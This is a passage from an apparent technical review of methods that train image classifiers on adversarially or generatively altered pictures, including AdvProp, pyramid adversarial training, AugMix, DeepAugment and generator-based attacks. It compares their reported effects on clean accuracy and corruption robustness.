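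*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) stylised pictures from an image generator and added them to the training set. Combined with simple random alterations, this gave 93.5% accuracy on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, 74.9% on that of CIFAR-100 and 50.9% on that of Tiny-ImageNet. Stylising made the synthetic pictures worse by a standard measure of image quality but more useful for training. The study did not use the full ImageNet, so it doesn't show how stylised training would affect a current architecture's clean accuracy there.

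### AdvProp and separate batch normalisation

Stylized-ImageNet is a fixed set of images, whereas AdvProp (adversarial propagation) keeps altering images during training to fool the current network, and trains on them alongside the clean ones. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) developed it mainly on EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks ranging from the small B0 to the large B7.

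Xie and colleagues first trained an EfficientNet-B3 only on adversarial images with bounded pixel changes. Its clean accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 81.7% for the ordinarily trained version. Switching to clean images for the last part of training recovered 3.3 of the 3.5 points. With EfficientNet-B7, the same switch beat ordinary training by 0.3 points. They suspected that the adversarial images were useful but had different statistics inside the network from clean images, which interfered with batch normalisation.

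Batch normalisation is a step that many convolutional networks apply after each layer. For each feature map, it computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the current batch of pictures and replaces every value $z$ with

$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where training sets the two numbers $\gamma$ and $\beta$. In testing, the network uses averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that it collected during training.

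An attack changes each pixel value only slightly, but the changes are chosen so that their effects on the network add up. Over thousands of pixels and many layers, they can shift the typical values in a feature map. If a map has mean 0 on clean pictures and mean 2 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on both, a batch with equal numbers of each has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.41. Normalisation then centres the clean pictures on −0.71 and the attacked ones on 0.71, and the network has to use the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for both.

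AdvProp therefore gives the network two sets of normalisation layers, which Xie and colleagues call main and auxiliary. All other weights are common to both kinds of picture. One training step works as follows:

```
take a batch of clean pictures x with labels y
x_adv      = attack(x, y), run through the AUXILIARY layers
loss_clean = loss on (x, y), using the MAIN layers
loss_adv   = loss on (x_adv, y), using the AUXILIARY layers
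update the weights to reduce loss_clean + loss_adv
```

After training, the auxiliary layers are no longer needed, and the finished network uses only the main ones.

An experiment supports the idea that clean and altered pictures need different normalisation. Running clean validation pictures through the auxiliary normalisation layers instead of the main ones, with the rest of the network unchanged, lowered accuracy by 3.4 points for EfficientNet-B0 and 1.9 points for B7. *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites later work suggesting that the separate values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ matter more than the separate means and standard deviations.

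Training a ResNet-50 on clean and adversarial images with shared normalisation layers lowered its clean accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp, which normalises the two kinds of image separately, raised it by 0.4. EfficientNet-B7's clean accuracy rose with either method, by 0.6 points with shared layers and 0.7 with separate ones. Xie and colleagues think that larger networks can represent both kinds of image in similar ways. They also limited the change to each pixel value to 4, whereas earlier studies that found losses had used a limit of 16.

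### Gains by network size

The table compares ordinary training with AdvProp. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers tend to get wrong. Each cell shows the figure for ordinary training first, then the figure for AdvProp, both in percent.

| EfficientNet | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3 → 77.6 | 70.7 → 66.2 | 6.7 → 7.1 |
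| B1 | 79.2 → 79.6 | 65.1 → 60.2 | 9.0 → 10.1 |
| B2 | 80.3 → 80.5 | 64.1 → 61.4 | 10.8 → 11.8 |
| B3 | 81.7 → 81.9 | 62.9 → 57.8 | 17.9 → 18.0 |
| B4 | 83.0 → 83.3 | 60.7 → 58.6 | 26.4 → 27.9 |
| B5 | 83.7 → 84.3 | 62.3 → 56.2 | 29.4 → 34.4 |
| B6 | 84.2 → 84.8 | 60.6 → 53.6 | 34.5 → 40.6 |
| B7 | 84.5 → 85.2 | 59.4 → 52.9 | 37.7 → 44.7 |

Corruption error fell for networks of every size. The gains on ImageNet-A were substantial only for the three largest, which also gained the most clean accuracy.

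The clean gains of the small networks are less certain than they look, because Xie and colleagues tried four attack strengths, with limits from 1 to 4 per pixel value, and the table shows each network's best result on the same validation set. With the strongest attack, B0 scored 77.1%, slightly below its accuracy with ordinary training, and B1 and B2 only matched theirs. B7 did best with the strongest attack, and even the weakest raised its clean accuracy by half a point.

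The models trained with and without AdvProp both used AutoAugment, a fixed set of random alterations such as rotation and shearing, so AdvProp improved on an already good augmentation recipe. Compared with basic cropping and flipping alone, AutoAugment raised B7's clean accuracy by 0.5 points, AdvProp by 0.9, and the two together by 1.2.

### Pyramid Adversarial Training

Vision transformers have no batch normalisation, so AdvProp doesn't apply to them directly. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, redesigned the attack instead. They reasoned that large, unrestricted changes to single pixels can destroy an object, whereas a change of brightness can alter every pixel value a great deal and leave the object recognisable. Their attack combines small changes to single pixels with large changes to whole square tiles:

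$$x'=\mathrm{clip}\big(x+20\,\delta_{32}+10\,\delta_{16}+\delta_{1}\big),\qquad |\delta_s|\le 6/255.$$

Here $\delta_{32}$ has one value per colour for each tile of 32 by 32 pixels, $\delta_{16}$ has one for each tile of 16 by 16, and $\delta_1$ has one for each pixel. The attack can change a pixel value by up to $120+60+6=186$ steps out of 255, compared with 4 in the usual pixel attack. The largest tiles divide a standard picture into a seven by seven grid, so the attack can resemble patchy coloured light.

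The search takes five steps towards a randomly chosen label. Herrmann and colleagues first tried raising the loss on the correct label, but the transformer learned to recognise the attack and classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones.

The method also required a change to dropout. Training usually applies dropout to clean images but not to attacked ones, so attacked images update the whole network and clean ones update only part of it. The method instead uses "matched" dropout, which switches off the same parts of the network for both.

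The table shows results for the transformer ViT-B/16, in percent. The last column is accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced this set.

| Training | Clean | Mean corruption error | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
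| Ordinary | 79.92 | 52.46 | 17.48 | 38.24 |
| Random pyramid noise | 80.06 | 52.49 | 19.15 | 39.78 |
| Pixel attack | 80.42 | 47.68 | 19.15 | 45.39 |
| Pyramid attack | 81.71 | 44.99 | 22.99 | 47.66 |
| Pyramid attack, unmatched dropout | 79.43 | 54.70 | 14.13 | 52.34 |

Training with the pyramid attack raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points, or about 900 more images classified correctly. Random noise with the same tile structure barely improved clean accuracy or corruption error, so the gain depended on searching for harmful changes. Accuracy also rose by 1.7 points on the relabelled validation set of Beyer and colleagues and by 3.3 points on ImageNetV2, so the gain does not come from imitating ImageNet's wrong labels.

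With unmatched dropout, the network did worse than the ordinary one on clean images, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A, but it had the highest score on ImageNet-R. This one change to the training procedure brought back the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness that had apparently been avoided. It also moved ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R scores in opposite directions, though both are average-case measures of robustness.

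Results on other architectures were mostly favourable. Training with the pyramid attack raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.7% to 77.5%, using separate normalisation as in AdvProp. It also raised the accuracy of MLP-Mixer, which has no convolutions or attention, by one point, whereas the pixel attack lowered it by one point. For a ViT-B/16 pretrained on the roughly ten times larger ImageNet-21K, clean accuracy rose from 84.4% to 85.4% and corruption error fell from 46.7 to 40.9.

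A much smaller transformer, ViT-Ti/16, lost 1.5 points when Herrmann and colleagues combined the pixel attack with fairly strong random augmentation, but gained 1.1 points when they used weaker augmentation.

### AugMix and DeepAugment

Two methods from overlapping research groups get similar or larger gains against corruption without using adversarial attacks. AugMix makes three altered copies of a photograph, each with one to three random operations, such as rotating it, shifting it or reducing the number of colour levels. It averages the copies with random weights, then blends the average with the original. This keeps the result varied but recognisable, whereas a long chain of operations can ruin a picture.

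In each training step, the network classifies the original photograph and two such mixtures. The loss includes a penalty if the three sets of predicted probabilities $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ disagree:

$$\ell(p_0,y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p),\qquad \bar p=\frac{p_0+p_1+p_2}{3}.$$

The penalty is zero when the predictions are identical. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues left out noise, blur, contrast and brightness because ImageNet-C tests them. In one of their examples, swapping colours removes an informative cue and makes a bird look like a different species.

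AugMix raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.1% to 77.6% and lowered its corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4. Adding stylised images lowered the error further, to 64.9, but reduced clean accuracy to 74.8%.

DeepAugment distorts each photograph by passing it through a network built to compress or enlarge pictures, while randomly zeroing, negating or otherwise changing that network's weights and internal values. The resulting picture is usually recognisable but has strange colours and textures. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues made two distorted copies of ImageNet this way and trained on them together with the original. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50, in percent.

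| Training | Clean | Mean corruption error | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 76.7 | 36.1 |
| Pixel-bounded adversarial training | 53.8 | 94.0 | 31.4 |
| Ordinary and stylised pictures | 74.6 | 69.3 | 41.5 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 65.3 | 41.1 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 60.4 | 42.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 53.6 | 46.8 |

The ordinary network's corruption error is 76.7 here and 80.6 in the AugMix experiments, which used different code. A four-point difference between papers may therefore have nothing to do with the training methods.

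Pixel-bounded adversarial training did badly on every measure, and the adversarially trained network made more errors than AlexNet on images altered by fog or contrast changes. It was trained with a fast method that uses one-step attacks, and its clean accuracy is well below the 62.4% that the pixel-trained ResNet-50 reached in the GAT experiments. Even so, its results contrast sharply with those of AdvProp, which uses the same kind of attack but lowers corruption error.

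DeepAugment alone reached a lower corruption error than the 66.8 that Herrmann and colleagues report for a ResNet-50 trained with pyramid attacks, even though their baseline was slightly better, at 74.9. Varied random distortions can therefore work at least as well against corruption as a search for harmful ones.

Combining DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 0.3 points but raised the clean accuracy of a larger network, ResNeXt-101, from 79.3% to 79.9%. AdvProp's gains in clean accuracy also grew with network size.

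Altering colours and textures seems to help with unfamiliar colours and textures, and much less with unfamiliar buildings or difficult scenes. On photographs of shop fronts, a network trained on North American pictures had an error rate of 27.2% on similar pictures and 56.7% on French ones. DeepAugment raised these error rates to 30.5% and 59.1%. On ImageNet-A, even combining DeepAugment with AugMix only raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.2% to 3.9%.

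### Extra computation and stronger augmentation

A fair baseline for these methods would use the same augmentation and amount of computation. AdvProp with a five-step attack takes about seven times as much computation as ordinary training, because each image needs five attack steps and two training passes, one on the clean version and one on the attacked version. Mei and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with equal computation budgets. Their corruption errors are on a different scale from those above, apparently because they did not divide them by AlexNet's.

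| Training | Relative cost | Clean accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 76.2 | 58.5 |
| AdvProp, five-step attack | 7 | 77.0 | 52.0 |
| AdvProp, five-step attack, 15 passes | 1 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| AdvProp, one-step attack | 3 | 77.5 | 54.3 |
| AdvProp, one-step attack, 35 passes | 1 | 73.9 | 59.6 |
| Fast AdvProp | 1 | 76.5 | 56.4 |

With equal training compute, standard AdvProp was worse than ordinary training on both measures. This comparison puts AdvProp at a disadvantage, since 15 passes through ImageNet are too few for almost any method. Training an ordinary ResNet-50 for seven times as long as usual would show whether AdvProp makes better use of a large amount of compute, but Mei and colleagues don't report that test.

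Fast AdvProp attacks only a fifth of the training images, with a single step, and reuses the calculations from the attack to update the weights. Its clean accuracy was 0.3 points higher than ordinary training with the same amount of compute. That difference is only 150 validation images, so a second training run could easily give a different gap. The 2.1-point improvement in corruption error is more convincing.

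AugMix also used extra computation, since its network trained for 180 passes instead of the usual 90 and processed three versions of each picture. Herrmann and colleagues state that longer ordinary training does not improve ViT-B/16. If so, extra computation alone can't explain their gain from pyramid training.

Augmentation may explain more of the variation in clean-accuracy gains. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (Chiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) repeats pyramid training on ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer than ViT-B/16. With only cropping and flipping, adding the five-step attack raised clean accuracy from 72.9% to 74.2%. With strong random alterations, ordinary training reached 79.8%, and adding the attack raised accuracy by only 0.26 points while lengthening training from 13 hours to 89.

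The gains on altered images persisted more. Even with strong augmentation, pyramid training lowered corruption error from 42.2 to 38.8 and raised ImageNet-R accuracy from 33.7% to 38.6%.

Chiang and colleagues also tried an attack that needs less compute because it uses one pattern for the whole dataset instead of a new one for each picture. It fooled the network far less often during training, yet it raised clean accuracy slightly more, to 80.3%. It improved corruption error by only 1.2 points, about a third as much as the stronger attack. A weak attack can therefore be enough to raise clean accuracy, though the full improvement in robustness appears to need a stronger one.

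Removing the loss on clean images from their lower-compute method reduced clean accuracy from 80.3% to 78.1%, 1.8 points below ordinary training.

### Accuracy under attack

Tsipras and colleagues' theorem concerns worst-case accuracy, so it is compatible with better accuracy on foggy or blurred images and paintings. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Herrmann and colleagues report accuracy under an attack on the finished network, and the latter say that adversarial robustness was not their concern. DeepAugment with AugMix has a worst-case score on ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that models may not be trained on.

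The larger EfficientNets faced five-step attacks with the usual limit of 4 per pixel value, and pyramid attacks allow much larger changes, so the training attacks were not always weak. But AdvProp's design gives little reason to expect the finished network to withstand them, because that network uses the main normalisation layers, which never process an attacked picture during training.

The auxiliary layers process attacked pictures, and the network is less accurate on clean pictures when it uses them. EfficientNet-B0 scored 73.7% on clean pictures this way, 3.6 points below the same model trained ordinarily, and B7 scored 83.3%, 1.2 points below. Part of the loss must come from normalising clean pictures with the statistics of attacked ones. The rest could be the accuracy that networks usually lose when they become robust. If so, AdvProp has moved that loss into layers that the finished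 network doesn't use. Testing the network against a strong attack such as AutoAttack, once with each set of layers, would show how robust it is with each.

Keeping clean images in the loss may also weaken worst-case robustness. Hsiung and colleagues tried this with TRADES on CIFAR-10, and their network was much less robust than the one trained only on altered images. TRADES differs from AdvProp, for example in lacking separate normalisation, so this result doesn't establish how AdvProp would perform. Xie and colleagues suggest giving each source of training images its own normalisation layers, and one could try this with GAT's composite attack. A useful test would report the same trained network's clean accuracy and its accuracy under the composite attack, using the same normalisation layers for both.

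## Training on images altered by a generative model

An image generator is a neural network that has learned to produce pictures like its training photographs. It can make changes that no simple formula can describe, such as giving a dog a longer coat or moving the crater of a volcano. In several experiments, training classifiers on images altered this way slightly raised their clean accuracy. Most of these experiments used faces, rooms or small pictures, and the most successful one on ImageNet changed its pictures very little.

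### Coarse and fine changes

In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) tested whether a classifier trained to withstand tiny pixel changes also withstands larger, more natural ones. They used BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. BigGAN turns random numbers and a class label into a picture through a series of layers. The early layers mostly determine broad properties, such as an object's shape and position, and the later ones determine edges, colours and textures.

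Dunn and colleagues altered the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, at 18 points in the generator:

$$a_i=g_i(a_{i-1})+\sigma_i\odot p_i.$$

Here $g_i$ is a layer, $a_i$ its activations and $p_i$ the change. The factor $\sigma_i$ is the normal spread of each activation, and scaling by it gives a change a similar effect on activations that vary a lot and those that vary little. For each generated picture, the researchers chose a wrong label at random and searched for a change that made the classifier return it. They allowed only a very small change at first and relaxed the limit slightly after each step. It takes a larger change to fool a more robust classifier.

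The table gives the average size of the change that caused the error. Sizes are comparable only within a column, because changes of the same size can look very different at different layers. Two of the ResNet-50 networks had adversarial training against pixel-bounded changes, one with a standard multi-step attack and one with a faster one-step attack.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | First six layers | Middle six | Last six | All 18 |
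|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.15 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 85.16 | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |
| Pixel-trained, multi-step | 57.90 | 33 | 21 | 141 | 36 |
| Pixel-trained, one-step | 55.45 | 29 | 22 | 102 | 35 |

Pixel-bounded training made ResNet-50 far more robust to fine changes, which had to be 14 to 19 times as large to fool it as with ordinary training. But it made the model less robust to coarse changes, which needed to be only about a third as large. Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers rely mainly on fine features such as texture, while pixel-trained ones have learned to ignore these and depend more on coarse features. Some coarse features, such as background colour, may be just as unreliable, because they often appear with a certain kind of object without being part of it.

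The EfficientNet had no adversarial training, but fooling it took changes as large as those needed to fool the pixel-trained networks when all layers could vary, and about three times as large in the early layers. Its clean accuracy was also 27 points higher. It had a better architecture and training method than the ResNet-50s, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause, but it shows that a network can combine robustness to some generated changes with high clean accuracy.

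Five human judges voted on the pictures, because BigGAN sometimes fails to draw the class it was given and a large change can turn one object into another. They first rejected generated pictures that did not show the intended class, an average of 53 out of about 192 per test, and then judged whether the altered versions of the rest still showed it. In the paper's graphs, an alteration that changed the class doesn't count as a successful attack.

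The search doesn't always find the smallest change. An attacker who can alter all 18 layers can leave 12 of them alone, so attacking all the layers should never require a larger change than attacking six. Yet for the pixel-trained networks, the average change found is about 36 for all the layers and 21 or 22 for the middle six. An error of that size makes small differences in the table unreliable, but it could not easily explain the gap between 89 and 33 in the early layers.

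### Adversarial Pivotal Tuning

*Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning* (Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, Adversarial Pivotal Tuning, that alters real ImageNet photographs, whereas BigGAN generates entirely new images. The method uses StyleGAN-XL, a generator trained on ImageNet against discriminators, which are networks trained to distinguish its images from photographs.

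The first step is inversion, finding an input that makes the generator reproduce a given photograph. StyleGAN-XL generates a picture from random noise $n$ and a style code $w$, a list of numbers that controls the picture's content and appearance. An optimizer adjusts both for 1,000 steps to make the picture as similar to the photograph as possible. It measures similarity by comparing a trained network's activations for the two images, which matches human judgement better than comparing pixels. The resulting style code, called the "pivot", produces a picture that is close to the photograph but misses some details.

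In the second step, the program holds the style code and noise fixed and adjusts the generator's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}+0.01\,\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+0.005\,\mathcal L_{\text{PG}}.$$

The reconstruction loss $\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$ keeps the picture close to the photograph. It also penalises changes to the pictures that the generator makes from nearby style codes, so that the adjustment stays local. $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is small when the classifier assigns the picture a wrong label chosen at random, and $\mathcal L_{\text{PG}}$ is small when the discriminators classify the picture as a photograph.

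The program stops when the altered picture $x'$ reaches a set distance from the photograph $x$:

$$\text{perceptual distance}(x,x')+0.1\cdot\text{pixel distance}(x,x')\ \ge\ d.$$

Christensen and colleagues set the limit at $d=0.2$ because larger values risked changing the object's class. Higher limits made the changes more varied, but the pictures lost detail, and one butterfly lost its antennae. Within the 0.2 limit, the method removed a mantis's eye, changed the model of a racing car and recoloured a crab's tail.

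Adjusting the weights was essential. When the program kept them fixed and changed only the style code, the results often no longer showed the original class. Their average similarity to the photographs, measured by the image-and-text model CLIP, was 63.9, compared with 91.6 for the full method.

In a user study with 25 people and 40 photographs, participants correctly labeled 95% of the originals and 90% of the altered pictures, compared with 12.5% for an earlier method that changed only StyleGAN-XL's style code. They rated the realism of the new method's pictures at 3.55 out of 5 on average. The gap between 90% and 95% is only two of the 40 pictures, so the study is too small to measure the rate of label changes precisely.

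The attack lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with PRIME, a random augmentation method, from 77.1% to 57.7%. If one in twenty altered images really changed class, as the user study loosely suggests, that could explain up to five of the 19.4 points lost. The attack also transferred to other networks. Images made to fool the ResNet-50 lowered the accuracy of a very large vision transformer from 87.0% to 73.8%.

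### Fine-tuning on 50,000 altered photographs

Christensen and colleagues then altered 50,000 ImageNet training photographs to fool the PRIME network and fine-tuned the network on the altered images. They tested the networks from before and after fine-tuning on 3,000 validation photographs, generating new attacks for each. Accuracy under attack rose from 57.7% to 60.2%, or 75 more photographs classified correctly.

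If the two tests had used unrelated photographs, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.577\times0.423}{3000}+\frac{0.602\times0.398}{3000}}\approx 1.27\text{ points},$$

which puts the gain at 1.97 standard errors, right at the usual threshold for significance. But both tests started from the same photographs, which makes the comparison more precise. If the results differ for 20% of the photographs, the standard error is 0.8 points and the gain is three times as large. At 10% it is 0.6 points, and the gain is more than four times as large. Sampling error alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. Another fine-tuning run might still have given a different gain, and the attack itself picks its wrong labels at random.

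The cause of the gain is less clear. Every altered picture has passed through StyleGAN-XL, which may leave traces that a network can adapt to. A useful control would be to fine-tune on the same 50,000 photographs, reconstructed with the generator but not altered to fool the classifier. If accuracy under attack rose by a similar amount, the adversarial changes would explain little of the gain.

Fine-tuning on other attacks lowered accuracy under pivotal tuning, to 51.2% with images altered by projected gradient descent and to 56.5% with three kinds of attack together. Fine-tuning on the generated images gave almost no protection against pixel changes, raising accuracy under projected gradient descent only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

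The main text does not report the fine-tuned network's clean accuracy, and even a small loss would matter because the gain is small. With a half-point loss in clean accuracy, the fine-tuned network would make fewer mistakes overall only if more than 17% of images were under this attack. With a one-point loss, that threshold would rise to 29%.

The altered images were made to fool the original network. As fine-tuning changes the weights, they may no longer be the hardest images for the network. Full adversarial training would compute new alterations at every step, which might produce a larger gain but would take far more computation.

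### Generated changes during the main training

Three other methods search for harmful changes during training. *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) presents AdvMix, which gives each face the fine style of another face. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) presents Generative Adversarial Training (GAT, unrelated to generalised adversarial training), which changes both coarse and fine aspects of generated pictures. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces Discrete Adversarial Training, which replaces small patches of a photograph and is the only one of the three with results for a network trained on all of ImageNet.

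The table shows accuracy in percent, first for ordinary training and then for the new method. The last column uses each method's own attack, except in the rows for Discrete Adversarial Training, which use a one-step pixel attack.

| Method | Task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvMix | Smiling or not, CelebA faces | 90.2 → 92.3 | 18.6 → 74.6 |
| Generative | Ten kinds of scene, LSUN | 88.9 → 89.5 | 0.0 → 78.4 |
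| Generative | Gender, CelebA-HQ faces | 95.7 → 96.2 | 0.0 → 83.6 |
| Generative | CIFAR-10 | 96.1 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 76.4 |
| Discrete, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1 → 76.5 | 12.2 → 30.7 |
| Discrete, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 79.9 → 81.5 | 44.3 → 51.8 |

Clean accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.1 points in every row. Accuracy under attack is not comparable between methods because the attacks differ so much.

### AdvMix on faces

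AdvMix divides a picture's style code into a coarse part $z_\parallel$, which may affect the label, and a fine part $z_\perp$, which should not:

$$P(y\mid z_\parallel,z_\perp)=P(y\mid z_\parallel).$$

If this holds, a classifier can in principle ignore the fine part without losing accuracy, just as it could ignore hue in a task where hue never improved the best guess. For faces, the fine part mainly controls the colour scheme, including skin tone and lighting, while the coarse part controls pose and other large features.

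Before training, a program searches for inputs that make the generative model reproduce each photograph, which takes 2,000 steps in the published code. During training, the program keeps the coarse part of each face, draws a random fine style and adjusts that style for seven steps to raise the classifier's loss. It may repeat this from up to five random starting points. The classifier then trains on the resulting image with the original label.

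Gowal and colleagues tested AdvMix on four facial attributes, using images of 64 by 64 pixels. AdvMix raised clean accuracy on all four, by 1.1 to 2.1 points, and was much more accurate under attack than any alternative. On the smiling task, choosing the fine style at random gave 90.4% clean accuracy and 23.5% under attack, compared with 92.3% and 74.6% for AdvMix.

Pixel-bounded training with a limit of 4 raised accuracy under attack to 60.9% on the smiling task. This fits Dunn and colleagues' finding that such training helps against fine changes, since AdvMix alters only fine styles. The training also raised clean accuracy on smiling by 0.9 points but lowered it on the other three attributes by 1.2 to 2.1 points.

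Gowal and colleagues used coloured digits to test when searching for styles works better than choosing them at random. They trained generators on red, green and blue digits in different proportions. When 99.9% of the digits were red, random styles rarely produced the other colours, and a simple classifier trained on them scored 53.6% on a test set with balanced colours. AdvMix's search found the rare colours because they caused errors, and raised the score to 85.0%. When the generator's training colours were balanced, random styles did better, scoring 88.6% compared with 85.1% for AdvMix.

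Separating fine styles from coarse ones is harder to justify on ImageNet. Skin tone is irrelevant to whether a person is smiling, but colour helps to tell a lemon from an orange. AdvMix would need a generator whose styles separate relevant from irrelevant changes for all 1,000 classes.

### Generative Adversarial Training on scenes

Poursaeed and colleagues avoid inversion by starting from new pictures that StyleGAN, an earlier version of the generator, invents. They alter the style variables $s$ and the noise $n$ by small steps, each of which makes the classifier more likely to return the label that it considers least plausible:

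$$s\leftarrow s-0.004\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s\,\ell(f(g(s,n)),y_{\text{least}})\big).$$

The noise follows the same rule with its own step size. The generator's layers control different features. In pictures of bedrooms, changing the top layers moves the camera, changing the middle layers replaces furniture, and changing the bottom layers alters colours and materials. During training, the attack changes one small group of layers at a time, which makes the pictures more varied. It discards any picture that doesn't fool the classifier within ten steps, because longer searches produce less realistic results. The classifier trains on equal numbers of clean and altered pictures.

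Poursaeed and colleagues paid three workers to label each of 4,800 altered pictures. The majority agreed with the intended label for 98.7% of pictures with changed styles and 99.7% of those with changed noise. However, the workers chose from a short list of easily distinguished classes, such as bedrooms and cars, so people would probably agree less often on altered pictures of similar bird species.

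The generator's quality seems to affect clean accuracy. Poursaeed and colleagues also trained classifiers on pictures from an older attack by Song and colleagues, which uses a weaker generator. Clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points on handwritten digits, 1.4 on house numbers and 1.1 on faces. Poursaeed's group attributes the losses partly to the pictures being less realistic.

Training on generated changes also gave some protection against other kinds of attack. On the LSUN scenes, the network scored 39.4% under a pixel-bounded attack, 47.8% under one that bends the picture, 52.3% under recolouring and 28.9% under an attack limited by perceptual distance. A network trained only against pixel changes scored higher under the pixel-bounded attack, at 56.7%, but only 5.1% under bending, 37.9% under recolouring and 2.8% under the perceptual attack, and its clean accuracy was 8.3 points lower. The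 comparison doesn't include a network trained in the ordinary way, so the improvement over ordinary training is unknown.

The ordinary networks score 0.0% under the method's own attack because the attack continues until it fools them. Poursaeed and colleagues don't say whether they computed new attacks against the networks trained on altered images, so the reported gains are also uncertain. If they reused images made to fool the ordinary networks, the test would be much easier, and accuracy under a direct attack would be lower than the reported 78.4%.

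In the same comparison, an AdvProp network appeared to combine high clean accuracy with robustness, scoring 89.4% on clean images and 57.6% under the pixel-bounded attack. AdvProp uses separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images, and the paper doesn't specify whether both tests used the same layers. If they didn't, no single version of the network achieved both scores.

### Discrete Adversarial Training on ImageNet

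Discrete Adversarial Training works with a vocabulary of visual "words". Its generator, VQGAN, divides a photograph into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each by the closest of 16,384 stored codes, then turns the codes back into a picture. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 784 codes. One training step works as follows:

```
x_rec = VQGAN(x)                      # encode and decode the photograph
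delta = 0.1 * gradient of loss at x_rec
x_adv = VQGAN(x + delta)              # some codes change
update the weights to reduce loss(x_adv, y)
```

The attack changes pixel values only to change the codes. Choosing the closest code is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so Mao and colleagues compute the gradient at the reconstruction and apply it to the original photograph. This avoids backpropagating through VQGAN. At the default strength, about 3.8% of the codes change, or 30 of the 784.

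Mao and colleagues borrowed the idea from language models, where adversarial training often improves accuracy on ordinary text. They argue that text attacks produce things people write, such as misspellings, whereas pixel noise doesn't resemble anything in a real photograph. They found that, in a ResNet-50's last normalisation layer, pictures altered with VQGAN had statistics much closer to those of clean pictures than pictures altered by pixel attacks did.

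The table shows what each part of the method contributes for a ResNet-50. All figures are in percent, and lower is better for mean corruption error.

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | One-step pixel attack | Mean corruption error | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13 | 12.19 | 76.70 | 36.17 |
| Reconstructed, no attack | 76.38 | 23.94 | 76.31 | 38.41 |
| 3.8% of codes changed at random | 76.47 | 29.01 | 74.71 | 40.19 |
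| 3.8% changed by the attack | 76.52 | 30.66 | 74.16 | 41.90 |
| 7% changed by the attack | 75.93 | 34.47 | 75.09 | 40.27 |
| 13% changed by the attack | 74.28 | 36.20 | 77.25 | 38.75 |

The default attack raised clean accuracy by 0.39 points, or 195 images, but most of that gain came from passing the photographs through VQGAN without an attack. Random changes to the codes accounted for about two-thirds of the rest. Reconstruction and random changes together also accounted for about nine-tenths of the gain under the pixel attack. Compared with random changes, the search added 0.05 points of clean accuracy, far too little to distinguish from chance, and 1.7 points on ImageNet-R. In AdvMix, by contrast, a search raised accuracy under attack by about 50 points over random changes. The tests differ, though, because Mao and colleagues measured accuracy under pixel attacks and average-case robustness,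 not accuracy under a search through the codes.

The trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy returns as the attack gets stronger. When the attack changed 13% of the codes, accuracy under the pixel attack was at its highest, but clean accuracy was 1.9 points lower than with ordinary training and corruption error was worse. A less faithful generator also lowered clean accuracy. The ResNet-50 scored 75.2% with the generator from DALL-E, an early text-to-image system.

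Clean accuracy still fell much less than with ordinary pixel-bounded training. In the same comparison, a ResNet-50 trained against pixel changes of up to 4 had 63.9% clean accuracy and a corruption error of 85.1. Mao and colleagues also tested their own networks with AutoAttack and found an improvement over ordinary training. However, they limited the change in each pixel value to 1 or less, at most a quarter of the usual limit, which is too weak a test to show robustness in the usual sense.

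The gains were larger for vision transformers. Discrete Adversarial Training raised ViT-B/16's clean accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered its corruption error from 54.5 to 44.7. Pyramid Adversarial Training gave almost the same results, with 81.7% clean accuracy and a corruption error of 45.0, so using a generator had little advantage on these two measures. On ImageNet-A, however, Discrete Adversarial Training reached 30.2% accuracy, compared with 23.2% for pyramid training and 19.0% for ordinary training.

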